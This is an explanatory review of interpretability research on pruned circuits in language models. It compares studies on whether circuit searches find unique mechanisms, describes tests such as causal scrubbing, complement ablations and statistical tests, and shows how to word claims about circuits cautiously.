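The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, two runs of the search on the same word-frequency band produced circuits that overlapped by only 38.5%. Circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, so most of the variation came from repeating the search rather than from changing the words. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

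Despite these differences, the circuits worked almost equally well on new data. A circuit from one run kept 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on another run's prompts from the same band. Edges selected in only one condition also helped in the others. When the researchers added such edges to the ones common to all five conditions, the largest model's accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the band where ACDC had found the edges and by 73 points on the other bands. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point.

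The researchers describe a shared core of edges that ACDC selected in at least three of the five conditions. This core recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in the models above 70 million parameters. But the edges selected in all five conditions alone reach 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Each of the five circuits can do the task, so the edges they don't all share seem able to substitute for each other.

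Transfer between bands was sometimes well short of perfect. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. On a second task, matching a verb to its subject, circuits again transferred well between bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

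They also tested the full models by swapping the residual stream at the final token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt's target at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. Moving an answer between prompts would work however the model had arrived at it.

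### Scoring nodes or edges

Scoring a circuit by its source nodes can hide differences between circuits. Suppose node U sends its output along 20 edges. One circuit keeps only the edge from U to V, and another keeps only the edge from U to W. Edge-level scoring corrupts the other 19 edges in each case, but source-level scoring leaves all 20 clean. Source-level scoring therefore tests the same network twice and gives both circuits the same score.

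Bayat Makou and colleagues found the 85-point gap between the two kinds of scoring when they tested the edges common to all five conditions in the largest model. Those edges alone gave an accuracy of about 12%, but keeping all the outgoing edges of their nodes raised it to about 97%. Someone who scored by node would conclude that these few edges were nearly the whole mechanism. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points.

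### A model with two known mechanisms

Good transfer between circuits would mean little if the tests couldn't detect different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the context and answer from a fixed table it memorised in training.

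Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but preserved the memorised answers, while ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. So the researchers knew before searching for circuits that these six models used different parts for the two rules.

Circuits from repeated runs on the same rule overlapped by 79% and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 14% expected from their sizes alone, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but it might miss two mechanisms that use the same attention heads in different ways.

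Changing a prompt's form can matter more than changing how common its words are. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared EAP-IG circuits for different variants of the same task. A circuit found on one variant was faithful to another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In one task, the model must track which items in the prompt belong together, and the variants put the relevant item in different positions. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 60% to 76%, while those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by 41%. Circuits also transferred less well between positions that were farther apart. These results suggest that one task definition can cover several mechanisms, or at least a mechanism whose parts change with position.

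### Changing the researcher's choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the search settings instead. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how these systems work, and a circuit could form part of that documentation. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts examining the same model would submit the same documentation.

The study examined the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of discovery objectives, ablation methods, corrupted prompts, metrics, size thresholds, prompt templates and random seeds, with all options taken from published implementations. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. The study then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about its size and main location in the model.

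Two randomly chosen circuits gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of the circuits, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28%. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to submit only if a large majority of defensible analyses lead to it. The most common statement fell far short of 80%, the loosest standard in the study. Using the same metric throughout lowered the rate of disagreement only to 59.4%.

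The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. This is weaker evidence for different mechanisms than it seems, because the figure depends heavily on the circuits' sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit of 10 edges can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one. Based on the number of circuits Mahale reports at each size, size alone limits the overlap to 4% or less in 47% of pairs, so the median would have been low even if every small circuit had been part of every large one.

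Circuit size also explains much of the disagreement between statements. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same statement, which must be "early layers, distributed" because no other statement was common enough. Random circuits of that size also all lead to a single statement, since they include edges at every head and MLP. So the "early" and "late" statements probably contradict each other mostly because they come from very large and very small circuits.

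Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the search results were more consistent than chance. But leaving size out of the statements barely changed the 27%, so analysts who agreed on a circuit's size would often disagree about where in the model it lies.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits behaved alike. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected from their accuracies if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale argues that circuits with one underlying mechanism should be interchangeable, and takes this result as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

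However, many of these circuits could hardly do the task. A third had only 10 edges, and accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. Guessing between two names gives 50%. Two circuits that guess will make unrelated errors, but this doesn't make them two mechanisms for identifying the indirect object. Weak circuits may have survived because of the selection rule. More than half of the surviving circuits passed under comprehensiveness, a metric that usually measures how much damage removing a part does, not whether the part works alone.

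Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance and reports most of these complications. The study has a single author and covers one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

### Searching for a circuit that avoids the last one

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. (They are a different group from the one that defined the AND, OR and ADDER gates.) They learned a mask over the edges of GPT-2 to find a circuit for the indirect-object task, then ran the search again with a penalty on every edge the first circuit had used. The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

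The researchers conclude that several distinct mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. They also found a circuit with only three edges. When they excluded any one of the three, the search could still find another good circuit.

Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, which left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place. If those edges were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept much of its ability, but it predicted the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Either the second circuit cannot work without the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when most of the model's other edges are off.

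The second possibility would fit Drori's findings, because these circuits also use zero ablation, which can create a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. The search also favours circuits whose removal ruins performance, so the 46% is partly a result of how the circuits were selected. The accuracy measure is lenient, since a circuit only has to rank one name above another. Wang and colleagues needed 26 heads to account for this behaviour, so a three-edge circuit is more likely to be a shortcut that pruning made available than the model's usual method.

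### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test all of them.

In the first experiment, a group of neurons passed the usual checks without carrying the information one would expect. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, choosing between two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the options by 27%, while 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The individual neurons' effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect. Zeroing the group also affected rephrased questions and ten new ones in the same way.

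But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, even when those questions had the opposite correct letter. The activations were nearly the same on every question. The model needed this constant signal to answer well, but Yavuz found no evidence that it contained information about Paris or any other answer. A comparison with random neurons can't distinguish such a signal from information about the answer, because it tests only whether the selected neurons matter more than others.

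The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 10 of 11 questions for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, and on 8 of 10 for Gemma 3 1B. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

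The whole group was rarely necessary. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In Qwen, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on 3 of the 10 questions where the full group did. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

However, separate subsets do not necessarily mean separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.5, any six neurons change the answer, so either half of the group is enough. If the margin is 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine share at least six. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs.

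Yavuz found separate subsets for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this finding is exploratory. The study is also small, with at most 11 questions per model, and has one author. Yavuz selected the groups mainly from neurons with strong individual effects.

### One mechanism or several

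The four studies of whole circuits in language models varied different things and had different standards for what counts as a working circuit, which may be why they seem to contradict one another.

| Study | What varied | Overlap between circuits | Test of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency and repeated runs | 37% to 80% on average, depending on the model | High transfer in most comparisons |
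| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* | Form of the prompt | 41% to 76% in one task | Faithful in fewer than half of pairs |
| Mahale | Settings of the search | 4% for the median pair | Errors almost unrelated |
| Chen, Jin and colleagues | Search penalised for reusing edges | 4.1% for one pair | Both circuits always right |

The two studies differ most clearly in the quality of their circuits. In the copying study, every circuit from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and using one threshold for each model kept the circuits similar in size. Mahale compared circuits whose sizes differed by a factor of up to a thousand, including many that performed close to chance. That design is suited to testing whether analysts would agree, but it can't show how many working mechanisms the model has.

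The disagreement about function is also smaller than it appears. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts, well above Mahale's 60%. But the circuits in those models had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. By Mahale's standard, the copying circuits' errors may be almost unrelated too.

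Two circuits can share a main mechanism and still fail on different prompts. Each search for a circuit drops a different set of small contributions, and these can determine the answer on prompts where the margin is narrow. Equal accuracy doesn't establish that two circuits share a mechanism, since two quite different methods could both be right 90% of the time.

The tasks differ as well. A model probably has few ways to copy a word after a repeated sequence, and Bayat Makou and colleagues describe their task as having only one mechanism. They varied which words appeared but not their positions. In the indirect-object task, a model can detect the repeated name by several known routes, and it may use different ones for different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which the circuits for individual prompts of this task fell into families by template.

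Whether two circuits count as different also depends on the choice of nodes. Li and Subramani found that in the Gemma 2 models, circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were identical for Boolean logic and indirect object identification, two tasks with little in common. When they used neurons as nodes, circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 12%. Large nodes can hide the difference between two mechanisms, but with small nodes, a single mechanism that uses slightly different neurons on each prompt can look like several.

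There is therefore strong evidence that a search can return many circuits for one behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the full model has as many mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly say their results directly support unstable searches and the existence of many equally good small circuits as sources of variation. The results are consistent with a model that has several independent routes, but don't establish that it does.

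## Tests that go beyond task performance

Two circuits can reach the same task score and still work differently. To find out whether either one explains the full model, researchers need evidence that the pruning search didn't already use. In most tests, they derive a prediction from the explanation, such as that swapping two activations will make no difference, and check it. The tests differ in which premise they check and in how much compute they need, from one extra run of the model to another full search.

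### Swapping values that should mean the same

One of the strictest tests is causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). An explanation of a network implies that some activations could be replaced with their values on other inputs without affecting the behaviour. The researcher makes those replacements and measures whether the behaviour persists. Chan and colleagues tried this on a small language model that continues repeated text and on a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

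Gao and colleagues divide the method into two conditions:

1. If the labels imply that two values of a node mean the same thing, swapping them must not affect performance.
2. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, performance must survive replacing its value with any value it takes in the pretraining data.

The first condition checks the labels, and the second checks that the removed parts did no work.

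The earlier neuron C is 1 at the end of "while" lines and after dictionary keys, and 0 everywhere else. Suppose that C alone determines whether the model predicts a colon, and that a researcher has labelled it "end of a 'while' line". To scrub C, the researcher replaces its value at each position with its value at a random position where the label has the same truth value. This changes nothing on the original task prompts, because C is 1 on every "while" prompt and 0 on every "return" prompt.

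In ordinary code, 99% of positions are not the end of a "while" line, and about 4% of those come after dictionary keys. At a dictionary key, the replacement value is therefore 0 about 96% of the time, and when it is 0 the model stops predicting the colon. The reverse error, an unwanted colon, occurs at about 4% of the remaining positions. The label fails the test only because the researcher used text that included dictionaries. The error rate averaged over all positions is just 7.7%, so it helps to look at different kinds of position separately.

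Scrubbing can also expose information shared between nodes. In the earlier example, the nodes were P = d + e and Q = d − e, where d is nesting depth and e is an unrelated concept. If the researcher labels both nodes "nesting depth" and takes their replacement values from two different inputs of the same depth, P + Q becomes 2d + e₁ − e₂ instead of 2d. Any part of the model that relied on e cancelling out will then compute the wrong result.

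For the second condition, suppose that the model also has a node D, which the circuit omits. The margin for the colon is

4C − 2 + 3D,

where D is 1 on "while" prompts and −1 on "return" prompts. Suppose also that D takes each of these values half the time in ordinary code, so its mean is 0. With D fixed at its mean, the circuit has a margin of 2 in favour of the right answer on every prompt. Its loss is 0.13, which meets the usual target of 0.15. With D set to a random value from ordinary code, the margin is 5 half the time and −1 the other half, and the average loss is 0.66, about the same as guessing. The mean hid D's contribution by giving it a neutral value.

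The more specific an explanation is, the more researchers learn when it passes. If someone claims that every node matters and that no two values mean the same thing, no swaps are allowed and the explanation passes automatically. Researchers can guard against this by including swaps that should change the output. Barez and colleagues describe tests in which researchers exchange activations between inputs that differ in some high-level variable and check whether the output changes to match. Geiger (2025) treats causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis as cases of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one.

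Scrubbing takes modest computation, since each set of replacements needs one run plus the runs that supply the new values. Most of the work is giving every node a label precise enough to determine which of its values are interchangeable.

Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully meet either condition. The circuits satisfy the first on some tasks but not consistently. For the second, the researchers mostly relied on mean ablation, which is weaker. They still consider their circuits a substantial improvement on earlier work with such fine-grained nodes, but they think full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

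### Restricting each node to two values

Gao and colleagues ran an experiment that forced every node to take one of two values, which partly tests the first condition. If a label only marks whether a concept is present, two values should be enough.

The researchers inserted a step function at each node that replaced activations below a threshold with a low value ℓ and those above it with a high value r. The threshold was halfway between ℓ and r. To choose starting values, they tried thresholds at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the node's observed range. For each threshold, they averaged the activations on either side, and they kept the pair of averages that harmed performance least. Switching suddenly to two values would make training difficult, so they began with the node's ordinary activation and gradually sharpened it into a step.

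All the circuits started from the same task loss, so any increase in loss measured the information lost. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, and for a fixed number of nonzero weights, larger models generally performed better.

Some nodes that failed the test were still understandable. One node in the bracket task has three meaningful values, for positions outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which makes the model pay more attention to recent tokens. These nodes need labels that account for the size of the activation, and failing the test doesn't make them polysemantic.

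Passing is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the procedure searches for just two values that work well, whereas causal scrubbing requires every value with the same label to work. A node like C would pass easily because it only takes the values 0 and 1, even though it responds to two concepts. The experiment also takes more compute than scrubbing because it involves training.

### Removing the circuit and testing the rest

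Researchers often pair the faithfulness score with the opposite test, removing the circuit from the full model.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, ran both tests on circuits for individual prompts, including multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU and ARC datasets. They score a circuit by its normalised deviation faithfulness, or NDF:

NDF = 1 − min(|m(N) − m(C)| / |m(N) − m(N′)|, 1).

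Here m is the performance metric, N is the full model on the original prompt, C is the circuit and N′ is the full model on a corrupted prompt. The score is 1 if the circuit performs exactly as well as the model on the original prompt, and 0 if their performance differs by at least as much as corrupting the prompt changes the model's performance.

The complements scored low on every dataset. On the exam questions they averaged 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as randomly chosen circuits. Wu and Barez conclude that the circuits are necessary for the model's answers.

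But complements scored low whichever search method produced the circuit, even when the circuit was poor. On MMLU, Wu and Barez's best method reached an NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, while ordinary EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to match it. The complement scores didn't reflect this difference. Wu and Barez explain that a circuit and its complement can both score low if neither contains a self-sufficient combination of edges. So a low complement score doesn't show that the circuit can do the task. NDF also penalises deviations in either direction, so a complement that greatly outperformed the model would score 0 too.

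Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing random components of the same total size. They also propose a specificity score, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested. If removing a circuit lowers performance by 2.0 units on the target task and by 0.5 on each of four other tasks, its specificity is 0.5. If it lowers performance equally on all five, its specificity is 0.2. Testing the removal takes one additional run over the data, and each control task adds another.

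### Sampling the completeness test

Wang and colleagues' completeness test checks for omitted parts in more detail, but the result depends on which subsets of nodes the researcher tries.

Suppose that a circuit has eleven nodes, and that removing any one of ten of them ruins both the circuit and the full model. The eleventh, B, has a backup, B′, that pruning dropped. Removing B alone reveals the omission because it ruins only the circuit, whereas removing any other nonempty subset ruins both networks. There are 2,048 subsets, so ten different random ones have about a 0.5% chance of including the one that contains only B. Removing each node on its own reveals the omission in at most eleven tests.

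Removing nodes one at a time can still miss a backup that the circuit omits. If the model has three interchangeable nodes and the circuit kept two, removing either of those two harms neither network. Removing both harms only the circuit, because the model still has the third. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, so there are only 26 single removals and 325 pairs to test. Passing these tests rules out only the omissions that those removals would expose.

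### Statistical tests of published circuits

Researchers also need to decide how large a difference counts as a failure. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced informal thresholds with statistical tests. Three of these are strict:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should each have about a 50% chance of outperforming the other. The test counts how often each one wins.
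- **Independence.** After researchers remove the circuit, what remains should know nothing about the task, so its score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing an edge known to be unnecessary. To get such edges for comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and assume that these do nothing useful.

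The tests covered six circuits from earlier papers. Two were artificial circuits hard-coded into a model, and researchers had found the other four in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing repeated text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
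| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues found that none of the four discovered circuits passed all three tests. The circuits were still far from random subnetworks, and two of them could lose 20% of their edges with little effect on how well they approximated the model. These results are from 2024 and don't cover circuits found by newer search methods.

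The indirect-object circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' more lenient minimality test, which lets researchers remove other nodes at the same time. Shi and colleagues removed one edge at a time and compared the effects with those of removing randomly added edges. If two edges duplicate each other, removing either one alone may have no effect, so this test can classify both as unnecessary even though the circuit needs one of them.

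The equivalence test ignores the size of differences. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the other half passes. Independence can fail for reasons unrelated to backups. For example, the remaining network might favour common names, which could make its scores correlate with the model's.

All three tests assume that the circuit is good and reject that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. A circuit therefore passes more easily when the sample is small or when the test corrects for checking many edges. With 1,000 edges and an overall error rate of 5%, the evidence against any one edge must reach the 0.005% level.

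The tests take fairly little compute because they don't require a search over circuits. Equivalence takes one run each of the circuit and the model, and minimality takes one run for each edge tested, plus the comparison runs. Shi and colleagues also offer a more lenient test, which compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. Researchers can make this test harder or easier to pass by choosing which random circuits to use.

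### Partial, random and adversarial ablations

If the omitted nodes do nothing, ablating any subset of them should leave the behaviour unchanged. The usual faithfulness score is measured only with all of them ablated. Pruning has already optimised the circuit to do well under that condition, so a good score is weak evidence that the nodes are irrelevant.

Partial ablations would expose the cancelling errors in the earlier example, where ablating each of fifteen nodes raised the margin by 0.5 and ablating each of another fifteen lowered it by 0.5. Ablating each of the thirty with probability one half typically moves the margin up or down by about 1.4. An adversary who ablates only the second fifteen lowers it by 7.5.

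Parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights, uses this idea in training. Early versions ablated random subsets of the weight components that a decomposition treated as unnecessary, and later versions used an adversary to choose the subsets that do the most harm. The same approach could test a pruned circuit. It would also make it harder for a circuit to depend on normalisation to amplify a weak signal, because that amplification works best when nearly everything else is off, and partial ablations leave much of the network on. This would not require freezing the normalisation factors.

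The adversary needs limits, because it can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Suppose that each of 1,000 irrelevant nodes shifts the margin by 0.01, up or down at random from prompt to prompt. Ablating a random half of them moves the margin by about 0.2. But for each prompt, an adversary can ablate the 500 or so nodes whose removal lowers the margin, for a drop of about 5.0. This would overturn most answers, even though no node carries consistent information.

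In parameter decomposition, the adversary must therefore make a single choice for a whole batch of prompts. With 100 prompts in the example, most of each node's noise averages out, and the adversary can lower the average margin by only about 0.4. In the cancelling example, the same nodes are harmful on every prompt, so this limit doesn't protect the circuit.

Random ablations take a few extra runs per prompt. An adversary requires a separate optimisation, which probably takes about as much compute as training another mask. Neither method checks the labels, and a circuit that survives a weak adversary might fail against a stronger one.

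### The effect of the metric and the replacement values

The circuit that contains C and omits D shows one reason why Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found circuit scores so sensitive to ablation choices in 2024:

| Replacement value for D | Margin | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| From a prompt with the same answer | 5 | 0.007 |
| Mean | 2 | 0.13 |
| Random value from ordinary code | 5 or −1 | 0.66 |
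| From a prompt with the opposite answer | −1 | 1.31 |

The way researchers normalise a score also matters. Wu and Barez used three marketing questions from MMLU to compare NDF with the usual score, which has the same form as MIB's f and takes the corrupted prompt as its baseline. They measured performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

| Question | Full model | Full model, corrupted prompt | Circuit | Usual score | NDF |
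|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5,000 edges) | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 (250,000 edges) | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 (5,000 edges) | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the second question, the usual score is above 1, which normally means the circuit outperforms the model. The circuit actually does worse, but the full model happened to do better on the corrupted prompt than on the original, which reversed the sign of the denominator. NDF avoids this problem and stays between 0 and 1, but it still depends heavily on the corrupted prompt. A difference of 0.14 gives a score of 0 on the first question, where corruption changed performance by only 0.12. The same difference would give about 0.67 on the third question, where corruption changed performance by 0.43.

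A score also becomes less reliable once researchers use it to choose the circuit. Wu and Barez's best method finds one circuit from the original question and up to nine from paraphrases, then keeps the one with the highest NDF. To see how much selection alone raises the score, they picked the best of ten random circuits. On MMLU astronomy questions, the best random circuit scored near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone can't explain a score of 0.6 with 5,000 edges. Between about 50,000 and 200,000 edges, however, the best random circuit scored higher than the circuit that EAP-IG found from the original question.

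Wu and Barez also checked NDF against a practical outcome. They took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured a stereotypical pronoun and removed gender-related dictionary features identified using the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF scores. Removing the features found with the highest-scoring circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the lowest-scoring circuits. The score therefore carries useful information about a circuit. Most of the bias remained even with the highest-scoring circuits, whose features, when removed, reduced a probability gap of 0.542 by only 0.063.

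The circuit scores in MIB, the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, depend only on outputs, so they don't measure whether the labels are correct, whether the kept nodes do their usual job or whether a different circuit would have scored as well. (A separate part of the benchmark tests methods for locating variables inside a model.)

The benchmark's corrupted prompts also determine what a circuit can explain. According to Wu and Barez, MIB corrupts multiple-choice questions in ways that preserve their meaning, such as replacing the option labels A to D with 1 to 4. The resulting circuits mostly contain edges for matching labels, not for working out the answer. Wu and Barez instead replace the question with a generic request to choose an option, so that their circuits capture how the model relates the question to the options.

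### Choosing a test for each failure

Barez and colleagues recommend evaluating an explanation for causal faithfulness, completeness, stability, necessity and sufficiency, and usefulness to people. They acknowledge that this could take too many resources for large studies. A researcher can first run the least resource-intensive test that could expose each failure, then use causal scrubbing or an adversary on the circuits that pass.

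Two checks take little compute because they need no ablations beyond those that define the circuit. The first compares each kept node's activations in the circuit with its activations in the full model on the same prompts. The second scores the circuit separately on prompts that the model gets wrong or answers by a narrow margin, where small contributions omitted from the circuit matter most.

Looking for rival circuits takes more compute, because it means repeating the search with fresh prompts or a new random seed and scoring the results by edge. The amount depends on the search method. On one indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 Large, Wu and Barez needed about five hours on an A100 data-centre chip to find a circuit with ACDC, but less than ten seconds with EAP-IG.

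| Failure | Cheapest test that can reveal it | Warning sign | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second meaning | Read the node's activations on text from outside the task | It responds to something the label doesn't mention | One run over the text, plus reading time |
| A dropped duplicate | Remove each kept node in turn from both the circuit and the full model | The circuit fails but the model doesn't | Two runs over the data per node |
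| Lost weak contributions | Compare circuit and model on errors and narrow-margin answers | They often choose different answers | One run of each |
| A changed role | Compare each kept node's activations in the circuit and the full model | The node distinguishes between inputs in only one of them | One run of each |
| A rival circuit | Repeat the search and score the results by edge | Circuits with similar scores share few edges | One search per repeat, from seconds to hours |

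## What may be claimed from a pruned circuit

A low loss after pruning shows that a few nodes can do a task while the rest of the model is frozen. It doesn't show that the full model does the task this way, or that nothing else in the model could do it. Each of these three claims needs separate evidence and wording.

### Six claims and the evidence for them

The table lists claims roughly from easiest to hardest to support. The wordings are invented, and letters stand in for the numbers a study would report.

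| Claim | Evidence it needs | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| These nodes suffice | The circuit's score, with everything else ablated, on prompts that the search didn't use | "With all other nodes fixed at their means, these nodes choose the right token on *a*% of new prompts." |
| The model needs them | The full model's score without them, compared with its score without random nodes | "Removing these nodes lowers the model's accuracy to *a*%. Removing as many random nodes lowers it to *b*%." |
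| They do this job in the full model | Activations and swaps inside the full model | "In the full model, this node is positive after double marks and negative after single ones, and swapping the two values swaps the prediction." |
| Nothing else matters for the task | Partial, random and adversarial ablations of the other nodes | "None of the *n* ablations tried on the other nodes moved the margin by more than *a*." |
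| No other account fits as well | Repeated searches, including some that penalise reused edges | "In *n* searches, every circuit that scored above *a* followed the same steps." |
| The account holds on other inputs | Predictions about the full model on new kinds of input | "The account predicted the model's answer on *a*% of lists longer than any in the task." |

Evidence for one claim doesn't support the others. Drori's nonsense circuit was sufficient for its task, but the full model couldn't do that task at all. His pronoun circuit would probably also pass the removal test, although its attention head works differently in the full model.

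No finite set of tests can establish that nothing else matters or that no other explanation fits, because both claims cover everything the researcher didn't try. The claims in the table are therefore worded as reports of a search and its result. Each claim should also include the inputs and the ablation method, because changing either can make it false.

### Two sentences rewritten

Take the sentence "The model closes strings with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges." It is short and easy to quote, but it covers far more than Gao and colleagues tested. Their prompts contained only strings that open directly after a round bracket, because their model treats the bracket and the quotation mark together as one token. A line such as *name = "Ada"* was outside the task. A supported version would be:

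One weight-sparse model trained on Python contains a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that chooses almost perfectly between a closing single and double quotation mark. This result is for strings that open directly after a round bracket, with all other nodes fixed at their average over the training data. Deleting the circuit's nodes from the full model severely harms its performance on this task.

The paper's removal test supports a claim about nodes rather than edges, because it ablates whole nodes. OpenAI's summary describes the model as failing when "these few edges" are gone, but ablating the circuit's four main components also disables their 32 other edges.

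A second overstated sentence is "Twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B carry the fact that Paris is the capital of France." The neurons that Yavuz selected did affect the answers, but their activations hardly varied between questions. A neuron typically differed from its average on other questions by 0.12, compared with a typical activation of 2.53, and the same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions. The evidence supports this instead:

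On ten two-option questions about capitals, setting 12 selected neurons to zero at the last token lowered the margin by a median of 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, so there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular capital.

Yavuz's results on two-step questions come closer to showing that neurons represent a fact. Copying in activations from a question about the first step raised the logit of the intermediate answer (e.g. Simba) and lowered that of the final answer (e.g. Scar). But activations from an unrelated two-step question also greatly reduced the margin, so Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

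The experiment was based on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Removing an 18-neuron "Lion King" group from Qwen3-32B lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons. Yavuz considers this a genuine causal experiment, but argues that such a result proves only that one sufficient intervention exists. It doesn't describe the mechanism the model needs. (Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's neurons.)

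Some authors already word their claims this carefully. Gao and colleagues express confidence only within their task distribution, and less for counting brackets than for closing strings. For tracking a variable's type, they write only that they "believe" the model uses the algorithm they describe. Before presenting any results, Mahale lists several conclusions that the data don't support, and admits to having first held two of them.

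A paper may describe its circuits more cautiously in one place than in another. In the main text, Gao and colleagues write that mean ablation verifies that their circuits "faithfully implement the model's underlying computations", but in an appendix they call the same circuits "by no means maximally faithful". Quoting only the main text would overstate how faithful the circuits are.

### What to report with a circuit

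Readers can judge a claim for themselves if the paper reports:

- the inputs, including anything that all the prompts have in common;
- the metric, and the full model's own score on it;
- the ablation method, and the data that supplied the replacement values;
- the circuit's size in nodes and edges, and the share of the model's performance it recovers;
- the number of searches, how many failed, and how closely the rest agree;
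- the effect of removing the circuit from the full model;
- what the nodes respond to on general data;
- how many of the nodes' edges the circuit leaves out;
- every edit made by hand.

Yavuz recommends reporting the full model's margin because, when the margin is small, many small subsets of a selected group can each change the answer. Yavuz also recommends comparing the effect of removing a group with the effect of giving it values from other inputs, the comparison that exposed the capital-city neurons.

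Failed searches matter because a selection rule can hide them. In Mahale's study, the threshold rejected 78% of the analyses that used one metric and 0.3% of those that used another, so the circuits that passed came disproportionately from the second metric.

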